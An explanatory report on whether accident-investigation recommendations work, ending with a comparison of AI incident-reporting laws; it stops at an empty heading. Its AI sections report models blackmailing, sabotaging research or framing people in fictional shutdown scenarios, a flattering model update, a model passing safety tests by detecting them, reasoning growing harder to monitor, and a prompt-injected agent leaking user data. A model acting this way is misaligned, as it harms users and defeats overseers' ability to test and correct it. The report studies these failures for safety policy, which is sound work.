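Some recommendations have almost certainly prevented accidents, but nobody knows what share of them do. Boards record whether the recipient of a recommendation acted on it, but hardly anyone measures whether accidents then became rarer. Researchers have studied whether accident rates fall after an accident. Rates often seem to fall, although some of the best-known results may be partly statistical artefacts, and the improvement tends to fade within years. The strongest evidence concerns individual devices, such as the ground proximity warning system, which alerts pilots who are about to fly into the ground.

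### Why boards stop at implementation

To find out whether a rewritten maintenance manual prevents crashes, a board would need to know how often such crashes happened before and after, how much flying took place, and what would have happened without the change. When a regulator imposes a rule on every operator at once, there is no group without the rule to compare against.

The rarity of accidents is probably the bigger obstacle. Suppose failures like the missing lock ring that brought down the seaplane near Mutiny Bay had been causing one crash every ten years on average. Even if the new manual changed nothing, there would be a 37% chance of no crash in the next decade and a 14% chance of none in the next two. Researchers usually stop attributing a result to luck when that chance falls to 5%, which would take 30 years without a crash, and most of the aircraft would probably have been retired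 by then.

Boards therefore judge effectiveness in advance, if at all. Even Canada's top rating, which takes the remaining danger into account, is an expert assessment made when the file closes, before any later accidents can be counted.

### Accident rates after an accident

The main statistical studies test whether organisations have fewer accidents after having one, and they treat a decline as learning. They do not track recommendations either, and a decline could come from completed recommendations, frightened managers or stricter inspectors.

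The largest effect comes from American coal mines. *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) analysed federal accident records from 1983 to 2006, covering 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents. According to a summary from Brigham Young University, where Madsen worked, a fatal accident cut the chance of another at the same mine by about 85% over the next two years. The effect then faded, and after about five years the mine was as dangerous as before. A minor accident lowered the chance of a fatal one by 7%, and only for a year.

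Madsen's data could not show why the risk fell. Madsen suspected that a death reminds miners to follow the safety procedures they already have. If so, new recommendations may have contributed little. Staff turnover could explain the forgetting. The industry lost 37% of its employees each year, and if everyone was equally likely to leave, about a tenth of those present at an accident would still work at the mine five years later.

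The 85% figure is less certain than the size of the data set suggests, because it depends on rather few repeat accidents. BYU's summary gives an average of one fatal accident per mine every 250 years. At that rate, only seven or eight of the 938 accidents would be followed by another at the same mine within two years by chance, and an 85% reduction would leave about one. Mines where people die are probably larger and more dangerous than average, which would raise both numbers, but they would still be small.

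Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied 310 US airlines that had 1,346 accidents and incidents between 1983 and 1997. They used regression to predict each airline's yearly accident and incident rate from its record over the previous three years, giving recent years more weight and controlling for size, age, profitability and other factors. The number of earlier events made little difference. One more event in the previous year was associated with a rate 0.04 lower per 100,000 departures, about 1% of the average of 4.07.

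The variety of causes mattered much more. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted the causes into 23 categories and measured variety as

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of an airline's causes in category i. An airline whose causes all fall into one category scores 0, and one with causes spread equally over four categories scores 1.39. A difference of one standard deviation on this measure, taken across an airline's events, went with about 1.66 fewer events per 100,000 departures, or 41% of the average rate.

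Haunschild and Sullivan think varied accidents help because they push an airline past simple answers such as "blame the pilot". This is a reasonable guess, and airlines with more varied experience did later have fewer pilot errors, but the pilots may have learned for themselves. Airlines with many events also tended to have more varied ones (correlation 0.82), so the effects of number and variety are hard to separate. Variety did not help the large major carriers. Among airlines with more complex fleets, accident rates fell as the whole industry gained experience, but the measure of industry experience also picks up better technology and new regulation.

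Rocket launches fail far more often than aircraft flights. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) examined more than 4,600 orbital launches from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. In the study's model, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from a failure after one year, but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. At that rate, half of the knowledge from a failure would be gone in about six years.

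Two NASA space shuttle launches show how a bad outcome changes the response to a similar problem. In 2002, a piece of insulating foam broke off during the launch of Atlantis and damaged a booster rocket, but the mission succeeded and there was little follow-up (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010). The next year, foam damage destroyed Columbia and killed all seven crew members, and the investigators recommended 29 changes.

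Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) used Columbia and the earlier loss of Challenger to develop a theory of why organisations forget. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* argues that a serious error shifts attention towards safety and away from goals such as innovation, and that attention drifts back as the memory fades. They tested this on 146 drug companies. According to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), 48 of them had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004, such as having to withdraw an unsafe product. Afterwards these companies applied for significantly fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles linked to new clinical trials, but this caution declined over time.

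The pattern fits the theory, but it describes what companies did and doesn't establish whether patients became safer. Companies may also have done some of the extra testing because regulators demanded it, without changing their own priorities.

### Learning that appears in random data

Some of this research may have found learning that never took place. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, simulated series of 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier outcomes. They applied a standard regression, which predicts each outcome from the running totals of earlier successes and failures. Past failures appeared to make later ones less likely, and this result was statistically significant far more often than the 5% of the time expected by chance.

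The cause is easiest to see if one cuts the series after each failure. Every piece except the last is then a run of successes that ends in a failure, so the failure always comes when the total of successes is at its highest for that piece. The regression therefore treats accumulated successes as a source of risk. But the real risk is constant, and the only way to fit it is to give each past failure a protective effect that cancels the rise. (Running totals also behave like a random walk, which makes the normal thresholds for significance wrong.)

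This artefact produces almost exactly the pattern Madsen and Desai reported for rockets, in which organisations learn from failure but little from success. Bennett and Snyder list both the rocket study and the airline study among studies that use similar models. They do not claim to have refuted either, since extra controls can weaken the artefact. The airline result seems less vulnerable to it, because Haunschild and Sullivan counted accidents over three years instead of keeping a running total from the start, which is close to the correction Bennett and Snyder recommend.

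Bennett and Snyder also applied both methods to records of American liver transplants from 1989 to 2011. With the standard method, they found strong signs of learning, but these were only about half as strong as the signs it produced from random data. With the corrected method, they found that after a patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient at the same centre faced a risk about 70% higher, though the margin of error was wide. They found no direct evidence of learning. However, they looked back over at most ten transplants, or about three months on average, so they would have missed any learning at a hospital that needed a year to investigate a death and change its procedures.

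Chance can also make a reform look effective. Slingshot Aerospace's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses* (2025) reports eight failures in 259 orbital launch attempts in 2024, a rate of 3%, compared with 6% the year before. A safety reform introduced at the end of 2023 would have appeared to halve the failure rate, but chance alone could easily produce a change that large. Governments and companies tend to order investigations after bad years, so the following years will usually look better whatever the investigators recommend.

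This fall back towards the average doesn't explain the coal mine result very well. It would return a mine's risk to its normal level and leave it there, whereas Madsen found that the risk dropped well below that level and then climbed back.

### Ground proximity warning

The effect of a single device is easier to establish, because investigators can work out whether it would have helped in a particular crash. In controlled flight into terrain, a qualified crew flies a properly working aircraft into the ground, water or an obstacle without realising the danger. Several studies in the early 1970s found that a ground proximity warning system could have prevented many such crashes (FAA, 1998). The NTSB recommended the system, and airlines had begun installing it voluntarily before the FAA made it compulsory in 1974 (Flight Safety Foundation). TWA flight 514 did not have one when it hit a mountain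 on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. AOPA describes the crash as the latest in a long series.

Large passenger aircraft had about 3.5 fatal crashes of this kind a year before the mandate and about 2 a year in the mid-1970s, according to the National Business Aviation Association's *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems*. A single year with two crashes would be weak evidence of improvement, because at the old rate about a third of years would have two or fewer. Five years at the lower rate would be much stronger evidence, because at the old rate a five-year total that low would occur only about 4% of the time.

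Other things changed in the same period. The TWA crash also led to calls for confidential safety reporting and for changes in how air traffic controllers communicate with pilots, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Accident rates had also been falling for years before airlines had to install the system. Figures reproduced by Haunschild and Sullivan show that eight of eleven large US airlines had a lower rate in 1966–70 than in 1957–60, with American Airlines' rate falling from 24.8 accidents per million departures to 7.7.

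Individual crashes provide better evidence of what the device could do. In October 1989, a small airliner without it hit high ground on the Hawaiian island of Molokai, killing all 20 people on board. The NTSB concluded that the device would have warned the crew early enough to climb over the terrain, and the FAA cited this finding in a later rule (FAA 1992).

But an aircraft could have the device and still crash. In 1989, the crew of flight 1851 heard the command "pull up" over the Azores and apparently did not act on it immediately. Six and a half seconds after the warning, the aircraft hit a ridge that it would have cleared by climbing about 100 feet. The NTSB believed that a clearer message, alternating "terrain" with "pull up", might have prevented the crash, and asked the FAA to revise the standard for the equipment.

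The original system also gave little warning of a steep slope ahead, because it measured the aircraft's height above the ground directly below. In the 1990s Honeywell developed an enhanced version that could warn of terrain ahead. In December 1995 American Airlines flight 965 hit a ridge near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. The NTSB then issued recommendation A-96-101, which appears in a report on SKYbrary. Unusually, it asked the FAA to examine whether the enhanced equipment was effective, and to require it only if it was.

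In 1998 the FAA proposed a rule requiring terrain-warning equipment on turbine-powered aircraft with six or more passenger seats, and it issued the rule in March 2000 (FAA (2000)). Owners had until March 2005 to comply, and NBAA (2000) complained that the rule ignored business aviation's excellent safety record. According to the SKYbrary report, controlled flight into terrain was the leading cause of death in commercial aviation when an American safety team of regulators and airlines first met, but loss of control later overtook it. One would expect this change if the equipment worked, but a rise in deaths from loss of control could also have caused it.

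The ground proximity warning system very probably saved many lives. The accident figures alone would not establish this, but there is also a simple physical explanation for how the system works, which investigators could test against one crash after another. They can't test a recommendation to improve a company's safety culture this way. The warning system is also one of aviation's best-known successes, so it is a poor guide to how well the average recommendation works.

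### Causes that investigators don't look for

An organization could carry out every recommendation it receives and still leave the main danger in place if the investigators missed it. The safety researchers Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel raised this problem in 2009, after examining eight manuals for accident investigators. Each manual contains assumptions about how accidents happen, and investigators who follow it tend to find causes that fit those assumptions, a tendency the researchers called "what you look for is what you find". The causes they find then become the list of things to fix.

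An airline executive gave Haunschild and Sullivan an example of how this could happen. The airline had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot decided to take off without removing ice from the aircraft. In the other, mechanics forgot to replace covers on the engines after a repair, and both engines lost their oil in flight. An investigator looking for individual mistakes would have found one in each accident and could have recommended more training for pilots in winter flying and for mechanics in final checks. The airline could have done both and reported a 100% implementation rate. Its culture would still have put on-time departure first, the priority that had led the pilot and the mechanics to hurry.

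But the airline did find the common cause, because two such different accidents prompted it to look deeper. This illustrates the main reply to the sceptics, which is that investigators who compare several accidents can look beyond what a manual told them to look for in each one. Haunschild and Sullivan's result on variety supports this reply only moderately, because they took their causes from NTSB reports. An airline's score therefore depended partly on how many kinds of cause the board's investigators had looked for.

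The warning system suggests another reply, which seems stronger where a similar barrier is available. A crew may fly too low because they misunderstood a controller, failed to notice that the autopilot had disconnected, or took a wrong turn in the dark. The warning sounds in all of these cases, so investigators did not need to fully understand why crews made such mistakes. But the system protects against only one kind of crash. It would not have helped the iced-up aircraft or the engines without oil, and the culture of hurrying would presumably still have caused other accidents.

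Neither reply settles the disagreement. To settle it, researchers would have to give the same accidents to teams using different methods, carry out each team's recommendations in similar organisations, and count the accidents that followed. This could take decades because such accidents are so rare.

### How much a high acceptance rate is worth

A high acceptance rate shows that a board asks for things that addressees are willing and able to do, and that somebody checks whether they did them. The effect on safety also depends on how much of the danger the recommendations address and how well the actions work. If those three factors were independent, the total reduction in risk would be

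share of risk addressed × share of recommendations carried out × reduction from each completed action

Suppose, for illustration, that a board's recommendations address half of all future risk and that each completed action removes half of the risk it addresses. At the NTSB's compliance rate of 82%, total risk would fall by about 20%. Perfect compliance would raise that reduction only to 25%. If the actions instead removed all of the risk they addressed, total risk would fall by 41% even at 82% compliance.

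The factors are not independent, because addressees choose which recommendations to carry out. If they prefer cheap and easy actions, as hospitals seem to when they choose training, the completed recommendations could be weaker on average than the refused ones, and the true benefit would be smaller than calculated. The benefit could also be larger than calculated, if addressees refuse recommendations because they would achieve little.

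Because organisations often choose whether to act on a recommendation, it is hard to measure the benefit by comparing those that acted with those that did not. Airlines that installed the warning system before the law required it were probably more careful in other ways, so comparing their safety records with those of other airlines would overstate the device's benefit. An airline that acted only after several crashes of its own might still have a worse record than its competitors, which would make the device look useless.

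An acceptance rate also gives every recommendation the same weight. In the NTSB's 82%, a briefing for air traffic controllers counts as much as a warning system for a whole class of aircraft.

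## What does this record predict for AI, and where does the comparison fail?

Most of the evidence on whether recommendations are followed up comes from aviation, railways, mines, hospitals and public inquiries. It suggests six predictions about how companies and governments will respond to AI incidents. These are inferences from other fields, and some are much better supported than others. The thresholds in the table are somewhat arbitrary, but fixing them in advance makes it harder to explain away a failed prediction.

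| Prediction | How to measure it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reporting will be better organised than follow-up. | For each large developer, look for a written procedure, a responsible person and a deadline, both for reporting incidents and for completing and checking corrective actions. | Follow-up procedures are as common as reporting procedures, and records show that people use them. |
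| 2. Companies will quickly make cheap technical fixes that one team controls. Changes to release schedules, staffing or authority will lag. | Sort promised actions into these two kinds and compare the shares completed after 90 days and after a year. | Companies complete both kinds at about the same rate. |
| 3. Companies will report what they did, but seldom whether it worked. | Count the post-mortems followed within a year by figures on how often the failure happened in real use before and after the fix. | More than half have such figures. |
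| 4. Recommendations will lapse if no named addressee has to reply. | After two years, compare the shares carried out with and without such an addressee. | The shares are about equal. |
| 5. Similar incidents will recur at other companies. | For each published incident, look for one with the same mechanism at another company between six months and two years later. | Fewer than a quarter have a later match. |
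| 6. Action will peak after a severe event and then fade. | Track safety staff and testing time before releases for three years after the event. | Both are still close to their peak after three years. |

### Reporting and follow-up

In the Dutch survey by Drupsteen and colleagues, organisations were far more likely to have formal arrangements for reporting incidents than for evaluating the response. AI seems to be starting from a similar position. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares incident reporting in nine American industries and concludes that the steps after a report, from investigation to monitoring the remedy, are "not yet mature in AI".

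Reporting can be useful even when follow-up is weak. Wei and Heim cite a study of laws that made companies report data breaches to state attorneys general. Complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average, possibly because companies became more careful once they knew they would have to report a breach.

### Quick fixes and slow ones

The prediction about quick fixes rests mainly on evidence from software and aviation. Wikimedia's engineers finished most of their follow-up tasks, many of them small, but the company-wide tool that Sillito and Pope described made no progress in five years. The FAA took eight years to require safety management systems.

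AI fixes can also be cheap. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised remedies for ten known faults in AI models, including deception and flattery. Each attempt involved training a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. Postponing a release, by contrast, can lose a company revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors.

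Some lag is normal, because in any company reorganising a department takes longer than changing a setting. The share of organisational changes still unfinished after a year is therefore more informative than the 90-day figure.

### Actions and effects

Investigation boards record whether the recipient of a recommendation acted, but not whether the action worked, and companies seldom check the results of their own actions. Of the six predictions, the one that AI companies will seldom check either is probably the most likely to be wrong, because testing an AI model is much easier than waiting for accidents. An AI developer can run a revised model through thousands of simulated incidents before releasing it.

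Some AI developers already publish such results. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports how often Anthropic's Claude models misbehaved in tests before and after changes to their training. The table specifies figures from real use because a better test score doesn't necessarily mean fewer incidents.

### Recommendations that nobody has to answer

A duty to reply to recommendations is neither necessary nor sufficient for a satisfactory response, though it does make silence easier to notice. The British government need not reply to a public inquiry's recommendations, and the fate of most of them is unknown. But the air traffic control contractors satisfied the NTSB without any duty to reply, while the FAA failed to satisfy it even though its parent department has such a duty. Many replies to coroners are missing from the public record despite a legal duty to reply.

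Specifying who should carry out a recommendation may matter more in AI because several companies can often fix the same problem. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) that reads hidden instructions on a web page and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The developer could screen what the agent reads more carefully, or someone could block the agent from known malicious sites. If a recommendation is addressed to "the industry", each company can wait for another to act.

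Testing this prediction would take a fair number of recommendations. Suppose addressees who must reply carry out 70% of recommendations, and the figure for the rest is 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

n = 7.84 × [0.7 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6] / (0.7 − 0.4)² ≈ 39

recommendations of each kind. One large investigation can produce that many, as the Washington collision did, but recommendations from the same investigation tend to succeed or fail together. Researchers would need several investigations, and they would have to allow for the possibility that recommendations with a named addressee are also better drafted.

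### The same incident at another company

Most of the earlier evidence on recurrence concerns repeats within one organisation or public service, so applying it to rival companies requires a further assumption. There are reasons to expect AI companies to share little. Wei and Heim note that developers compete with each other and have been reluctant to disclose technical details about their models. They also describe a confidential reporting scheme for American railways that only 23 of 800 companies joined, although it was modelled on a successful one in aviation. Trade unions help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions.

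Models from different companies share weaknesses. Research by Anthropic found that models from across the industry sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. The developers had built those models before anyone published the finding, so it isn't evidence that they failed to learn. This is why the test ignores the first six months after an incident becomes public. Growing use of AI would also produce more matches even if every company learned something, so a better test would use incidents per million uses, if companies released the numbers.

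### Attention that fades

Safety gains in the coal mines Madsen studied and drug companies' caution after serious errors both faded. Neither result can reliably predict how quickly this would happen in AI, where another incident might occur before attention to the last one has faded.

The number of corrective actions completed each month would be a poor measure, since it falls as a company works through its list. Staff and testing time are better measures because a company has to keep paying for them. But a decline in either may be harmless if the fix was a redesign that works without anyone's attention.

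### Central updates and repeatable incidents

AI developers have some advantages that other industries lack. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can update every copy at once, whereas the FAA's 2000 rule gave aircraft owners five years to install terrain-warning equipment. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models in use, and found that major providers already had the basic technology for 15 of them in commercial production. But these controls mostly depend on whether the company running the model is willing to use them. Ansari rated none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that runs a model itself and wants to evade control.

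A central update can also spread a mistake to every user. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update that made one of its models excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial.

Only a few companies build the most capable models, so an investigator would have few developers to persuade. By contrast, the NTSB had to go through the FAA to reach many small charter operators. But many other companies build products on top of those models, and some fixes will depend on those companies. The small number of developers also makes it harder to study how they learn from incidents, because Madsen could compare thousands of mines and no similar sample of AI developers exists.

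Perhaps the biggest advantage is that AI investigators can often put the same model back in the same situation with one detail changed. The NTSB's simulation of the Washington collision could not show how the pilots would have responded to a warning. Kutasov and colleagues varied the name of the AI in a fictional scenario and found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often under any name other than Claude. This helped them trace the problem to gaps in the model's safety training, which had consisted mostly of conversations and hardly covered situations where the model could act for itself.

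### One company as designer, operator and investigator

In aviation, separate organisations usually build an aircraft, fly it and investigate its crashes. AI developers often do all three jobs. Wei and Heim note that most of them provide the service people use. Anthropic's *Alignment* web page, for example, lists the company's own investigations into cybersecurity incidents and unintended actions by its models. Such reports can be very informative, but the company chooses what to investigate and holds most of the evidence.

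Public incident databases usually lack that evidence, including a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and to give investigators access on request. But Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that companies that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records.

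Models' written reasoning is also becoming less useful. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. For an investigator, this is a bit like losing part of the cockpit voice recording. Researchers can examine a model's internal activity instead, but outsiders need the developer's cooperation unless the developer has released the model's weights.

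### Short-lived models and released weights

Developers often replace an AI model within months. Most NTSB recommendations stay open for years, and at that pace a recommendation about a particular model could easily outlast it. A board that used the NTSB's labels might close many recommendations as "no longer applicable" without knowing whether the replacement models had the same faults. Recommendations about how a company trains and tests its models would stay relevant for longer.

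Because developers replace models often, they also have frequent chances to build in a fix. Anthropic has used the methods described by Kutasov and colleagues in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. But the same fix can work differently in another model. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models could adopt different values after identical alignment fine-tuning, which is further training meant to make a model behave as intended. Their values depended on the documents about intended behaviour that the researchers had used in earlier training. A company that copies a competitor's fix, or reuses one in its own next model, therefore needs to test it again.

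Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download and run it. They can't update or recall the downloaded copies. Ansari notes that further training can remove safeguards built into the model, although controls on the platform that runs it may survive. A regulator can't withdraw such a model the way it can ground every aircraft of a given type, because nobody knows where all the copies are.

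### Why a completed fix may not work

A fix can reach every copy of a model and still do little except improve a test score. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of those reduced it to about 1%.

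Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits of other situations, yet a company could easily have reported the training as a fix that removed 95% of the problem. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes the remaining problems harder to detect.

Broader training worked better. The researchers trained the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, even though in the test the model faced the dilemma itself. This training matched the best test result with about 1/28 as much text, and the model also did best in the separate audits. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

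This matters for incident follow-up because the obvious response to an incident is a narrow fix. A company can turn the incident into a test, train the model until it passes and record the action as complete. That is sometimes enough. Kutasov and colleagues think direct training is sensible for narrow faults, such as a specific trick for getting round a model's rules. It is harder to tell whether a fault is narrow or a symptom of a wider problem.

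Researchers disagree somewhat about how often alignment training carries over to new situations. Lindsey wrote that it "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But the best fixes found by Chen and colleagues also worked on a test the agents had not trained for, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed fixes by 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, these were well-understood faults with established public tests, and a new kind of incident may have neither a known cause nor a good test. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) notes that discussion of why traits become more or less common during reinforcement learning still relies mostly on qualitative arguments.

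A model can also pass a test because it detects that it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become better at detecting them. When researchers partly suppressed that awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the same model's near-zero blackmail rate to training on similar scenarios. Both explanations could be right, since that training may have taught the model to detect tests.

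Even a genuine score of zero failures is compatible with many failures in use. If a model passes all of 1,000 independent tests, its failure rate could be as high as about 0.3% (the 95% confidence limit), or about 3,000 failures in a million similar situations. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, and it gives no limit for situations the tests don't cover.

The scale used in the hospital studies ranks redesign above training, and these fixes could be judged the same way. Training a model on better examples has some of the weakness of training staff, although it reaches every hosted copy and doesn't depend on a person remembering a rule. Taking away an agent's access to a tool it doesn't need is more like redesigning the equipment. An agent that can't send money won't send it to the wrong person, however it was trained. But such limits can make an agent less useful, so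 companies have a commercial reason to prefer more training.

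## What do AI incident reporting rules collect, and who must act on a report?

AI developers have a legal duty to report the most serious incidents in California and the European Union, and will have one in New York from 1 January 2027. The European rules also require the company to investigate the incident and respond to it, while the two American laws require little more than a date and a short description. None of these rules requires an outsider to check later whether a fix worked. This is consistent with the prediction that reporting will be better organised than follow-up, but the prediction was about companies, which can follow up thoroughly even when the law doesn't require it.

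### What counts as a reportable incident

Legal definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm has to have happened, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" excludes near misses. It covers a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

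California's law, SB 53, covers only "frontier" models, roughly the largest and most capable ones, and uses the term "critical safety incident". Three of its four kinds of incident require actual harm:

- death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model

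The fourth, which is closer to a near miss, covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. New York's RAISE Act adopted California's definition. An earlier version of the act had set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

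The same event can therefore be reportable in one place and not in another. A recruitment system that illegally rejected women could count as a serious incident in Europe, but not in California. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, California's definition wouldn't cover the theft, while the EU's code of practice for advanced models gives the developer five days to report it. A model that tricked its developer without causing harm could be reportable in California, but probably not under the European definition.

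### The rules side by side

| Question | EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | EU code of practice (most advanced general-purpose models) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does it apply? | Disputed: August 2026, or December 2027 and August 2028 | Underlying duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
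| What triggers a report? | A serious incident | A serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | A critical safety incident | California's definition |
| How soon? | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Who receives it? | A national regulator or the EU's AI Office | The AI Office and, where applicable, national regulators | The Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
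| Must anyone investigate? | The provider | The developer | The state must review the report, but has no duty to investigate | The required contents don't include an investigation |
| Must the report state corrective action? | The provider must take it; the article doesn't list a report's contents | Yes, whatever the developer has done or plans | No | No |
| Must an outsider check the fix? | The regulator must act within seven days; no later check | No | No | The report contains no fix to check |
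| What must be published? | Nothing, under this article | Nothing, under the incident commitment | A yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | A yearly anonymised summary from 2028 |

All the deadlines depend on what the company knows. In Europe and California, the clock starts when the company becomes aware of the incident or discovers it, and in New York it can start when the company determines that one has occurred. A company therefore doesn't miss the deadline if it hasn't noticed the incident. This could matter often. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

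### What Article 73 asks of companies and regulators

High-risk systems include AI used in recruitment, education and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it) has two days to report an infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement, 10 days for a death and 15 days for any other reportable incident. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

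The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. While investigating, it must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is valuable for AI because an investigator can often put an unaltered model back in the same situation, but developers can replace a hosted model within hours.

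A European regulator has seven days from the notification to take "appropriate measures". It has far more power than an investigation board, which can't order anything. But after a week it may know only what the company wrote in its first report, whereas the NTSB took a year to finish investigating the Washington collision. The early measures will therefore probably limit the immediate danger, and the article sets no date for returning to the case once the cause is known.

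Article 73 also leaves some incidents to other laws. For AI in medical devices, and for some systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties, it requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights law. A full count of AI incidents in Europe will therefore have to combine records from several regulators.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which also changed who handles the reports. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises advanced AI, now has sole authority over most systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. It will receive the incident reports for those systems.

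According to the law's recitals, on EUR-Lex, if a national regulator asks the AI Office to act on such a system, the office has four months to say whether it will, and must give reasons if it won't. This resembles the American Secretary of Transportation's duty to answer the NTSB within 90 days. However, the AI Office owes its answer to another regulator, and no similar duty makes a company answer safety recommendations from an outside investigator.

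### When Article 73 starts to apply

The Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Whether it also postponed incident reporting is less clear. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the delay covers only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* supports this reading for AI in some regulated products. But *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the later dates for incident reporting too.

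The later dates seem more realistic because the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and a duty on providers of high-risk systems would be hard to enforce before those rules apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also does not list high-risk incident reporting among the areas where enforcement began in August 2026, though a cautious company would report anyway.

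A provider might have had trouble finding an authority to report to. In June 2026, Forkast reported that only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the authorities that oversee the EU AI Act, although the deadline had passed the previous August. The Commission also missed its deadline. It was due to publish guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025, but opened a consultation on a draft that September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latvijas Banka still lists the guidance as a draft.

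Many existing systems may never be subject to the duty. According to Orrick, high-risk systems for sensitive uses that are on the market before December 2027 will have to meet the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies them later. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which have until August 2030 to comply.

### Who decides that an incident is over

The most demanding reporting rules are in the EU's code of practice, which developers of general-purpose models can voluntarily follow to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Its section on serious incidents, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to developers of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be about five to 15 such developers.

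A developer's first report must describe the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and any response the developer has made or plans. It can also recommend action to the AI Office. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must update the report at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of resolution and must include a root cause analysis that covers the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. It must also cover any related patterns the developer has detected, which can include data on near misses.

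These contents are close to what an accident investigator would want, and better than most of the hospital reports that Kwok and colleagues reviewed. The weakness is how the code's glossary defines a "resolved" incident: the developer must have adopted corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related risks. The definition doesn't require the AI Office to agree that the measures are adequate, or the developer to show that they worked. At the NTSB, by contrast, only a board vote can close a recommendation.

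The code requires developers to keep assessing the risks from their models, taking serious incidents into account, and a conscientious developer would test its fix as part of that. The AI Office can also ask its own questions, though how often it does will depend partly on how many staff it has. In 2025 the experts who led the code's drafting urged the Commission to expand the AI safety unit to 100 people.

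### California and New York

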